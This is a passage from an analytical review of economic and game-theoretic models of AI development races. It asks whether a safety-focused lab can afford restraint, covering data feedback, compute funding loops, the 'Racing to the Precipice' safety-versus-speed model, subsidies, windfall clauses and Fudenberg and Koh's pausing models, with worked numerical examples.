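Δ = (1 − δ) × the sum over future periods t = 0, 1, 2, … of δ^t × [f_I(t) − f_E(t)]

Here f_I(t) is what data would add to the incumbent's product after t more periods of winning every customer, f_E(t) is the same for the entrant, and δ is the present value of 1 received a period from now. The threshold is thus a weighted average of the incumbent's current and future data advantages, with each firm's data calculated as if that firm won every customer.

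For example, suppose the incumbent has already learned all it can, and its data add 5 to the value of its product. The entrant's data add 2 today and would add 3, 4 and then 5 in the next three periods if it won all the customers. If δ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.56. An incumbent whose data advantage is currently worth 3 to every customer can therefore lose to an entrant whose underlying product is only 0.6 better.

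To win, that entrant has to sell below cost at first. Per customer, it loses 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4 in the first three periods and earns 0.6 from the fourth period on. The plan is barely profitable and needs investors willing to wait. If δ were 0.5, the entrant's product would have to be 2.1 better.

A restrained lab whose rivals have gathered more data could recover in the same way, provided it had a better product or would eventually learn more. But Hagiu and Wright assume that a losing firm has no fixed costs and can stay in the market indefinitely. They suggest that a real firm might cover its fixed costs with income from its other businesses. A large technology company could do this more easily than a lab that sells only AI.

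Prüfer and Schottmüller reached a more pessimistic conclusion for followers. In their model, two firms take turns to invest in quality, and the cost of an improvement depends on how many customers the firm had in the previous period:

cost = γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

The size of the improvement is x, and D is the firm's previous market share. γ determines how quickly the cost rises with larger improvements, and α measures how much customer data help. If α is 0.4 and γ is 1, a firm that cared only about current profit would improve its product by 0.4 if it had three quarters of the market and by 0.2 if it had one quarter.

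Over a long enough period, the market tips from almost any starting gap in quality. An increase in the initial gap grows by at least a fixed percentage each period. Quality in this model has no upper limit, unlike production costs that fall to a floor, so the leader never reaches a maximum at which the follower could catch up.

The follower eventually gives up on improving its product, and the leader, no longer threatened, also invests very little. If AI labs behaved this way, progress would slow after a careful lab lost. That slowdown might lower total risk, but the surviving lab would be the one that had taken fewer precautions.

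Prüfer and Schottmüller found that declining product quality and data sharing both work against tipping. If products lose a fixed share of their quality each period, as they might when customers' tastes change, the better product loses more. With α at 0.4 and γ at 1, their result guarantees tipping only if the loss is below about 9.5 percent a period. Sharing customer data removes the leader's cost advantage in improving its product.

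A market in which AI labs learned from their customers could fit either model. A follower with a better product and patient investors can still win if the value of extra data levels off, but has much less time to catch up if more customers always make the next improvement cheaper. In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright say that data usually create weaker network effects than a telephone system does, and are less likely to lead to lock-in.

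### From revenue to compute and back

Money may matter more to a frontier lab than data. A more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more compute to train a still more capable model. Gan's scenario leaves out this loop because each lab's compute grows at a fixed rate.

The strength of the loop depends on how much a delay reduces revenue, what share of compute is funded by revenue, and how much compute speeds up research. Suppose a lab that is a month behind earns 10 percent less than if it had kept up, and revenue pays for half of its compute. It can then afford 5 percent less compute. If quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, as Gan assumes, the lab works about 2.5 percent more slowly and loses another 0.08 months over the next quarter. The delay therefore grows by about 8 percent a quarter. If revenue paid for all of the lab's compute, it would grow by about 15 percent.

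The effect would take longer to appear in a lab that had ordered its data centres years in advance. It would be weaker if customers were slow to change suppliers, or if the lab cut other spending to protect its research.

Of the models above, the loop most resembles Prüfer and Schottmüller's, in which having more customers now makes it easier to improve quality later, and quality has no upper limit. The main difference is that a firm in their model can get customer data only from its own customers, whereas a lab can get money from other sources. Investors who believe a delay is temporary, or a parent company, can pay for the compute that the lost revenue would have bought.

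Outside funding can also strengthen the loop. If investors fund whichever lab they expect to lead, a lab that is slightly delayed may lose funding as well as some of its customers. The lab could then decline because investors expected it to, much as customers' expectations can be self-fulfilling in Katz and Shapiro's model.

AI developers can also copy one another more easily than the firms in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. Prüfer and Schottmüller note that a firm can hire a competitor's engineers, but the competitor still has its customer data. Much of a frontier lab's knowledge, however, is held by its engineers, published in its papers or revealed by the behaviour of models that anyone can buy and study. A lab that is behind can use this knowledge to catch up more cheaply, though it may have to wait for the leader to make the advances first.

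### When a gap keeps growing

A simple rule can combine these forces. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers:

next quarter's gap = (1 + φ) × this quarter's gap + d

The gap is how many months the restrained lab is behind, and d is the delay that the safety tax adds each quarter. Net feedback, φ, is the rate at which a gap widens by itself minus the rate at which spillovers close it. If lost revenue widens a gap by 8 percent a quarter and copying closes 20 percent of it, φ is −0.12, compared with +0.08 without copying.

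The table uses a tax of half a month per quarter, so the lab runs a sixth slower than its rivals. Under Gan's assumption about diminishing returns, giving up about 31 percent of its research compute would slow a lab by that much. The last column shows how much of the delay from a single three-month pause remains after three years, if the lab has no other tax.

| Net feedback (φ) | Gap after 4 quarters | Gap after 12 quarters | Long run | Gap 12 quarters after a single three-month pause |
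|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | Settles at 2.5 months | 0.2 months |
| 0 | 2 months | 6 months | Grows by half a month every quarter | 3 months |
| +0.1 | 2.3 months | 10.7 months | Grows faster and faster | 9.4 months |

When φ is negative, the gap stops growing once spillovers close as much of it each quarter as the tax adds. At φ = −0.2, this happens when the gap reaches 2.5 months, because spillovers then close a fifth of it, or 0.5 months, each quarter. A lab that can tolerate being 2.5 months behind can sustain the tax indefinitely.

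After the eighth quarter, with φ at +0.1, the feedback adds more to the gap than the tax does. If the lab dropped the tax after three years, the gap would still widen by more than a month in the following quarter. If the lab halved the tax from the start, the gap would take less than a year and a half longer to reach 10.7 months.

A lab would struggle to tell early on which case it was in. After a year the three gaps differ by less than a month, and outsiders can rarely measure a lab's progress that precisely. The sign of φ also matters less over a few years if φ is close to zero. After three years, the gap is 5.4 months at φ = −0.02 and 6.7 months at φ = +0.02, so a lab that expected the race to end by then would have little reason to care which value was correct.

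φ probably changes with the size of the gap. Customers might tolerate a model that is slightly out of date but leave in large numbers once it is more than three months behind, much as buyers in Arthur's model all switch to the leader at a certain point. If φ were −0.2 up to three months and positive beyond that, a tax of 0.5 months a quarter would be safe because the gap would stay below 2.5 months. A tax of 0.7 months would be unsafe because the gap would grow towards 3.5 months and cross the three-month threshold.

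Positive feedback can also help a restrained lab if it starts far enough ahead. With φ at +0.1 and a tax of half a month per quarter, a lead of exactly five months stays the same, because the feedback adds as much as the tax takes away. A lab that started six months ahead would be eight months ahead after three years despite the tax, while one that started four months ahead would lose its lead in a little over four years.

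## Racing to the Precipice and later models in which safety is traded for speed

In the patent-race and increasing-returns models, a lab can lose by delaying, but no firm can cause a catastrophe, so delay has no safety benefit. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the danger of catastrophe. Its model is the basis for the "race to the bottom" that Askell and colleagues later applied to AI companies.

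### Capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, whatever precautions the other teams took.

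A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, its payoff is 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The ceiling μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. If μ is 0.1, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of full safety. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only 1 point, and the more skilled team usually wins.

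Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was nearly true in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. If all teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the gain is ε × es/μ.
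- If it wins, which happens 1/n of the time, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (en)

with a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Teams are therefore less careful when there are more of them, when they mind losing more, and when skill counts for less.

### One team moves to full safety

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, equilibrium safety is 0.5. Each team wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

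If team A moves to full safety while team B stays at 0.5, A wins only when its capability exceeds B's by more than 0.5. That happens 12.5 percent of the time, so A's payoff halves to 0.125. The chance of disaster falls only to about 44 percent, because B wins the other 87.5 percent of races and is as careless as before.

Armstrong and colleagues did not work out the unilateral case, but their formulas also cover smaller steps:

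| A's safety (B stays at 0.5) | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 percent | 0.25 | 50 percent |
| 0.6 | 40.5 percent | 0.243 | 46 percent |
| 0.7 | 32 percent | 0.224 | 43.6 percent |
| 0.83 | 22 percent | 0.185 | 42.6 percent |
| 1 | 12.5 percent | 0.125 | 43.8 percent |

In this model, a lab can reduce risk through partial restraint. A safety level of 0.7 lowers total risk by as much as full safety does, but reduces A's payoff by a tenth instead of half. A team in equilibrium has already balanced speed against safety, so the first small increases in safety hardly change its payoff. Beyond about 0.83, extra caution by A makes a disaster slightly more likely because A loses so many races to B.

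The result also depends heavily on enmity and on how much skill matters. The next table again shows one developer moving to full safety while its rival's safety level stays the same.

| Two teams | Equilibrium safety | Change in the restrained team's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 0.5 | −50 percent | 50 → 44 percent |
| μ = 1, e = 0.75 | 0.67 | −16 percent | 33 → 26 percent |
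| μ = 1.5, e = 1 | 0.75 | −7 percent | 25 → 16 percent |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 1 | None | 0 |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 1 | None | 0 |

In the last two rows, both teams already choose full safety out of self-interest. With e = 0.5, a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win more often, but its payoff would fall from 0.75 to about 0.74.

Adding competitors, by contrast, raises the risk of disaster. With μ and e back at 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.33 in a three-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 and then 80 percent. If one of three teams moved to full safety alone, its chance of winning would fall from 33 percent to about 1 percent. One of five teams doing the same would win about once in 16,000 races, and total risk would barely change.

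### If the rival reacts

So far B has ignored A's restraint, which fits a model in which both teams choose at the same time. But a lab can announce a policy and let its rivals see it. Suppose A commits to full safety, and B learns of this before choosing.

Against a fully safe A, B's best response is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82. When the teams were level, cutting safety by 0.01 raised B's chance of winning by one percentage point. Now B already wins seven races in eight at a safety level of 0.5, and the same cut adds only half a point. B also has more to lose from a disaster, because it now expects to win.

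A then wins a third of the time, and its payoff rises to 0.33, from 0.25 before it held back. B's payoff also rises, to 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent. Holding back unilaterally therefore raises A's payoff by a third if B sees it, believes it and responds, but halves A's payoff otherwise.

A would find it hard to make B believe its promise, because once B has moved to 0.82, A could raise its payoff to 0.43 by breaking the promise and choosing a safety level of 0.7. A promise that A can quietly drop should therefore not change B's behaviour.

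### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues next let each team learn its own capability but not its rivals'. A team with capability c then chooses

s = c / (en − e + 1)

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each picks a safety level equal to half its capability. Strong teams can afford caution and weak ones gamble, but the strongest team still always wins.

If capabilities are public, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

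The reason is that the leader must make overtaking unattractive. To beat a leader with safety s, the follower has to go just below s − Δ, and would then have a payoff of about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

So Δ/e is the most safety the leader can choose without tempting the follower to overtake it, which is zero if the leader has no lead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the maximum is 0.3. With an enmity of 0.5, it is 0.6, because the follower would have to drop its own safety to 0.3 to win, and would do equally well by losing to the safer leader.

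Suppose the leader holds back further than that, with the lead at 0.3 and enmity at 1, and the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. If the leader raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.5, the follower wins with a safety level just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 70 to 80 percent. If the leader raises its safety to 1, it still loses for certain, but the follower needs to drop only to 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent. A leader that cared only about total risk would accept this defeat, but one that cared about winning would never go above 0.3.

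Comparing the three cases led Armstrong and colleagues to their most surprising result, that knowledge can be dangerous. These are the chances of disaster with two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| μ = 4, e = 1 | 0 | 8 percent | 23 percent |
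| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if every team is weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. The last row, where enmity is low and skill matters little, is an exception.

The effect of adding teams also depends on what the teams know. If teams know only their own capability, extra teams make a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 19 to 44 percent, but at μ = 4 the same increase lowers the chance slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. In the other two cases, adding teams always increases the danger.

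### Races that luck can decide

A follower that scores 0.01 less than the leader always loses in *Racing to the Precipice*. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, which are again capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

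e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The number m, which they call decisiveness, is a form of contest sensitivity that measures how strongly a given advantage raises the odds of winning. Suppose a state that is level with its rival gives up 0.1 of performance for safety. Its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to 47.5 percent if m is 1, 27 percent if m is 10, and less than 1 percent if m is 50.

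The same parameter, decisiveness (m), also affects how careful states are. If cutting corners gives little advantage, they have little reason to do it, and as m approaches zero they choose full safety. When capabilities are secret or unknown, greater decisiveness raises the risk unless the risk is already zero. The danger of public information also depends on m. In one set of calculations with high enmity, openness was more dangerous than secrecy only when m was above about 6.

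Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent heavily on the project. It later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by then, and that alone could explain the hurry.

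Another version of the model covers the case where the loser's work is dangerous too. At one extreme, both teams' safety levels affect the risk equally, whoever wins. In the two-team example with μ = 1 and full enmity, equilibrium safety then drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because a team that slows down for safety bears the whole disadvantage of doing so but controls only half of the risk.

In this model, if one team moves to full safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 to about 3 percent and its payoff from 0.125 to 0.02, but total risk halves, from 75 to 37.5 percent. The team's caution reduces total risk even when it loses, because it has removed its own share of the danger. A lab's restraint can therefore reduce total risk much more if any lab can cause an accident during development than if only the first lab to finish can cause one.

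### Cheaper compute

Capability in these models is a gift of nature. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy it. Each lab pays for compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance: p = B × X_p^β
- safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute a lab uses for performance and safety, and β and α are the rates at which each grows with compute. A and B measure how productive the lab is. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Safety, s, is in odds, so s = 4 means odds of four to one against that lab causing a disaster. A lab's chance of winning is its share of the labs' total performance.

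A restrained lab loses far less in this contest. Suppose α and β are 0.5 and θ is 1, and each of two labs uses 80 chips for performance and 20 for safety, which gives each a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If one lab moves 40 chips from performance to safety, its chance of winning falls only from 50 to 41 percent, while the total risk of disaster falls from 36 to 27 percent. Since a disaster would destroy the prize, the lower risk offsets much of the lost chance of winning, and the lab's expected winnings fall by just 6 percent.

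Jensen and colleagues found that when labs are identical, cheaper compute makes AI safer if θ is less than α/β and less safe if θ is greater. This is because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies a lab's safety odds by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, odds of 4 to 1 improve to about 4.8 to 1 if θ is 0.5, stay the same if θ is 1, and worsen to about 3.4 to 1 if θ is 1.5. In the last case, the lab has more compute for safety than before, but not enough to make up for how much harder its AI is to control.

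### Which developer to help

Jensen and colleagues also studied subsidies for a single lab, since cloud companies already offer AI developers special prices, as Microsoft did in its partnership with OpenAI. A very large subsidy makes the race safe, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured lab can use its discounted compute for precautions. A small subsidy can increase the danger, since safety depends on the size of the gap between the labs, as it does with a lead of Δ.

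In the model, whether a funder should support the more careful lab depends on why that lab is careful. One lab may think safety is hard to achieve while its rival thinks it is easy. If they disagree strongly enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, it is better to help the careful lab. A funder shouldn't give more compute to a developer that believes safety takes no effort.

But a lab may instead be careful because it would lose more in a disaster. In many of those cases it is better to subsidise the less careful lab. Giving the careful lab extra compute puts pressure on its rival to take fewer precautions. Giving the less careful lab extra compute lets it spend on safety, and the careful lab, though now behind, doesn't cut its own precautions by much. In one example, where one lab would lose twice as much as the other in a disaster, a half-price offer to the less worried lab gave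 the safer result at every value of θ tested. In another, where safety was easier to produce and performance harder, making the offer to the more worried lab became safer once θ was high enough.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer and checked their claims at a finite number of settings, so they found patterns but did not prove that they always hold. The patterns still cast doubt on the idea that a careful lab necessarily makes the field safer by becoming stronger, because its added strength may put more pressure on the developers least able to resist it.

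### More firms, the same resources

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each extra team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead examines what happens when more firms share the same total resources. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond the human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival.

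They find that splitting the industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A simpler example, which is not theirs, shows how this can happen. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is the fraction of its resources that it puts into safety, and losers get nothing. In equilibrium each of n equal firms devotes (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its resources to speed, which is 33 percent with two firms, 40 percent with three and 44 percent with five. If one of two firms doubles its spending on speed, its chance of winning grows by a third, from 1/2 to 2/3. For one of five firms it grows by two thirds, from 1/5 to 1/3, so extra speed helps a firm proportionally more when it has more rivals. In this example the first few firms cause most of the loss of safety, and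 the share spent on speed never reaches half however many firms enter.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, measured in firms. Below it, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the firm that does it, but above it, firms race even though the expected value is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

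Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster that gives every firm a payoff of −100, and otherwise gives the winner 20 and the other firms nothing. The winner's expected payoff is 16 − 20 = −4, while a firm that stands aside as an equally risky rival builds AGI can expect −20. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so. This situation cannot arise in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because its payoffs are never negative.

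Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on safety reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. When there are few firms, they can spend some of the extra resources on safety, and the risk can fall. Limits on compute could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry and reduce it in a fragmented one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of such limits depends on how quickly safety scales with compute. A regulator would need to know both how quickly safety scales and whether the industry is above the critical size, and these may favor opposite policies.

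According to UChicago Harris, if a firm can credibly commit to going slower and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This is the most important result for a lab considering restraint, and it agrees with the two-team example, where A gained by binding itself to full safety. It also explains why a cautious government project could make the race safer even though it adds a competitor, because private firms would be racing against a project that would not neglect safety to go faster.

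A firm gets this benefit only if its commitment to hold back is credible. Its rivals must be able to verify that it is holding back and expect it to continue.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Most of these models let each developer choose only once, which exaggerates the risk of restraint if a lab can speed up again later. This assumption can also hide the danger that safety declines gradually. Armstrong and colleagues describe the race as a ratchet, in which each team reduces its precautions a little, then a little more in response to the others. A model with a single choice shows only the end of that process and leaves out the period when a lab might still stop it. Fudenberg and Koh's model drops the assumption by letting firms with a shared hazard adjust their speed continuously. Evolutionary models in which developers copy whatever has worked for others also drop it.

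A second assumption, made by Armstrong and colleagues, is that at full enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel and colleagues allow catastrophe to be worse than losing, in a model where states either pause or accept a 15 percent risk. For two evenly matched states in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that a state should join a rival's pause if it considers catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. It should pause while the rival races only if it considers catastrophe almost nine times as bad.

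The assumption of a single winner also matters. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first and release it later. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market, but not all of it. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it and pays for part of the harm.

In such a market, a lab that waits can learn from a rival's release whether its own system is safe. Suppose two labs use such similar methods that either both systems are safe or neither is. If they are safe, the first lab to release earns 10, then another 7 after the second lab enters and earns 3. If they are unsafe, the first lab pays 40 in damages and the second stays out. With a 20 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, going first earns 5.6 on average and following earns 2.4. At 30 percent, going first loses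 0.1 on average and following earns 2.1, so waiting is the better choice.

Choi and colleagues find that firms rush when the risk is fairly low. At higher levels of risk, too few firms can end up releasing early, because each hopes to learn from the other. When the risk is high enough, no firm releases early, with or without competition. A rush is more likely when the first mover has a bigger advantage. It is also more likely when the systems are more similar, because taking customers early is most valuable if the rival's product will work too. These findings all depend on a bad release being reversible, since a lab gains nothing from watching its rival's mistake if the mistake is a catastrophe.

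A leader's caution can also affect whether a laggard deploys. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, deploys a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. The leader could then give up part of a large lead by being cautious without doing harm, but if it let the laggard catch up, the laggard might deploy the technology, as the leader feared.

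Safety need not slow a developer down. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be low or even negative, as it might be for self-driving cars, which customers are unlikely to buy unless they are capable and safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies a language model to firms that build products on it. Competition leads those firms to invest more in safety, but it also cuts the profits that pay for the investment, so strong competition can make the whole system less safe. The supplier's safety work benefits every firm that uses its model. The return on that work grows with the number of customers, so a popular lab may have a commercial reason for caution that a lab with few customers lacks.

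### Income and a share of the prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams earn nothing until one of them finishes. Labs now sell their AI models during the race, and *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, is among the papers that add returns before the finish.

The effect of such income depends on whether a disaster would destroy it. Suppose each lab has a business worth K that it keeps unless there is a disaster, and the winner also gets a prize worth V. Enmity then becomes V/(V + K). If the business and the prize are worth the same, enmity is 0.5, and two teams with μ = 1 both choose full safety. If the prize is worth three times as much as the business, enmity is 0.75, and a team that moves to full safety alone loses 16 percent of its payoff instead of 50 percent. Money that a lab has paid out to its shareholders does not have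 this effect, because a disaster in the model cannot take it back. If a lab can earn the income only by releasing models quickly, the income becomes another reason to hurry.

Developers could also reduce enmity deliberately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a rule that a winner who makes a very large profit donates part of it to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because some of the profit goes to things the losers also value.

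If both teams in the original example pledge half of the prize to causes that each values at 60 percent as much as having the money, enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 and equilibrium safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even after the donation.

Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. But in this example, a pledge by one team alone would also help. The rival would receive something even if it lost, so it would raise its safety to about 0.65, and the pledging team could then set its own at about 0.59. The chance of disaster would fall from 50 to 38 percent, and the pledging team's payoff would rise slightly, to 0.26. Unlike a slowdown, the pledge does not require the team to give up speed. However, the rival must believe that the winner would pay, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with that much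 money might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

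## The view that restraint is affordable: shared catastrophe and the choice to pause

A catastrophe would hurt every lab, so even a selfish one has a reason to be cautious. A lab also risks less by slowing down if it can speed up again later. Together, these two points are the best argument that a lab interested only in profit can afford to hold back.

### A race with a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is impossible while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster becomes possible, and the risk can grow with the firm's distance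 from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β, so both firms gain if they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

The worked example sets α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, with a discount rate r of 3. If we take one unit of time to be ten years, full-speed progress raises a firm's profit by 20 percent a year, its rival's full-speed progress lowers it by 10 percent a year, and the firm discounts future profits at 30 percent a year.

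If both firms keep to the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk, and each firm is worth 4 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year, but the firms face the hazard. If that hazard is a constant 9 percent a year, each firm is worth 3.45 times its current annual profit.

Pacing together is at least as good as racing together when

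λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The effective hazard, λ_eff, is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. The right-hand side is the growth the firms give up by pacing. Pacing slows them by 1 − g, and each unit of joint progress would have raised profits by α − β. In the example, the lost growth is 5 percent a year.

### Waiting for the follower

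Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm with the racing strategy always moves at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on who is ahead:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A leader may race a little further, but then waits for its rival. It moves with the threshold if it is on it, and pauses if it is above it.
- Firms that are level move with the threshold. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, and if they are far above it, they race.

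In the example with a 9 percent hazard, level firms would pause only if the threshold would catch up within about 15 months. In a longer pause, they would lose too much growth and remain in danger for too long, since a model that is already too capable stays risky while they wait.

The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs, which are 5 and 10 percent a year in the example. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium but permanent pacing is not. If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. The upper cutoff uses α alone because a leader whose rival always races suffers from the rival's progress whether or not the leader slows down.

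Suppose one firm is on the threshold with a one-year lead. If it slows to half speed while its rival races, the rival catches up after two years. The table shows the leader's value as a multiple of its current annual profit.

| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader waits, then both pace | Leader waits, then both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent a year | 4.35 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 9 percent a year | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
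| 15 percent a year | 2.86 | 3.70 | 3.07 |

At 3 percent, the leader should race. At 15 percent, it should wait even if its rival will never hold back, because two safe years are worth more than the lead. In the middle row, the choice depends on how much the leader trusts its rival to wait too. Waiting raises the leader's value by 7 percent if the rival then joins and lowers it by 1.5 percent if the rival keeps racing, so the leader should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 17 percent likely to join.

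### What the condition leaves open

The lower cutoff is the point at which a firm has nothing to gain by racing if its rival follows the pacing strategy. Reaching it does not guarantee that the rival will follow that strategy if the firm slows down. Between the cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but two firms that expect each other to race will still race.

A firm also has to be ahead to reduce the danger by itself. If two firms are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier, and the hazard is the same as if both had raced. At a 9 percent hazard, a firm that kept to the threshold forever while its rival raced would be worth 2.56 times its annual profit instead of 3.45. It would lose about a quarter of its value without reducing the hazard. Restraint costs the leader in the table little because the leader stops holding back once the rival draws level.

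Even so, a firm that pauses alone has some protection. Its rival then controls the frontier alone and would lose its own profits in a disaster, so the rival has a reason to let safety catch up. Fudenberg and Koh use this argument to calculate a minimum value for each firm, and from that a maximum chance of disaster by any given date. This maximum holds in every equilibrium, including those in which firms react to the whole history of the race, provided that the firms start level on the threshold, g is greater than one half and r is greater than α.

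These results do not prove that a restrained lab would survive. In the model, profits shrink but never reach zero, and firms have no data centres to pay for, so they cannot go bankrupt. A real lab with heavy fixed costs might not last the two years that the leader spends waiting.

A firm's own safety work also does not raise the threshold, so the model covers the choice to slow down but not the benefit of moving compute into safety research. If such research made the threshold rise faster, firms would give up less growth by pacing, and pacing would be easier to sustain. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

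### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can stop only once. They argue that a firm that disbands its teams and gives up its infrastructure may find it too costly to restart.

The leader loses much less by pausing first if it can restart later. If a leader with a one-year lead and a 9 percent hazard stops completely while its rival races on, it loses less than 4 percent of its value compared with racing, provided it can restart when the rival draws level a year later. If it can never restart, it loses a third.

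The source of danger also differs between *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and *Racing to Ruin*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of using a capable model, which continues during a pause, from the hazard of building a stronger one, which a pause removes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models the first hazard, while in *Racing to Ruin* all danger comes from advancing the frontier and ends once both firms have stopped. Stopping together is therefore worth more in *Racing to Ruin*, although stopping alone is riskier.

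If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the frontier ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced, which Fudenberg and Koh call the monopolist's stopping point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed that its rival would stay at its current level. That belief makes the firm overestimate what it can gain by continuing, so a better-informed firm would also stop by that point.

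In both cases the firm stops when the hazard reaches the rate at which further progress would raise its own profit. Suppose each year of progress makes a firm's market 10 percent more valuable, and a firm one year ahead takes about 65 percent of the customers. Suppose also that the hazard starts at 5 percent a year and doubles every year.

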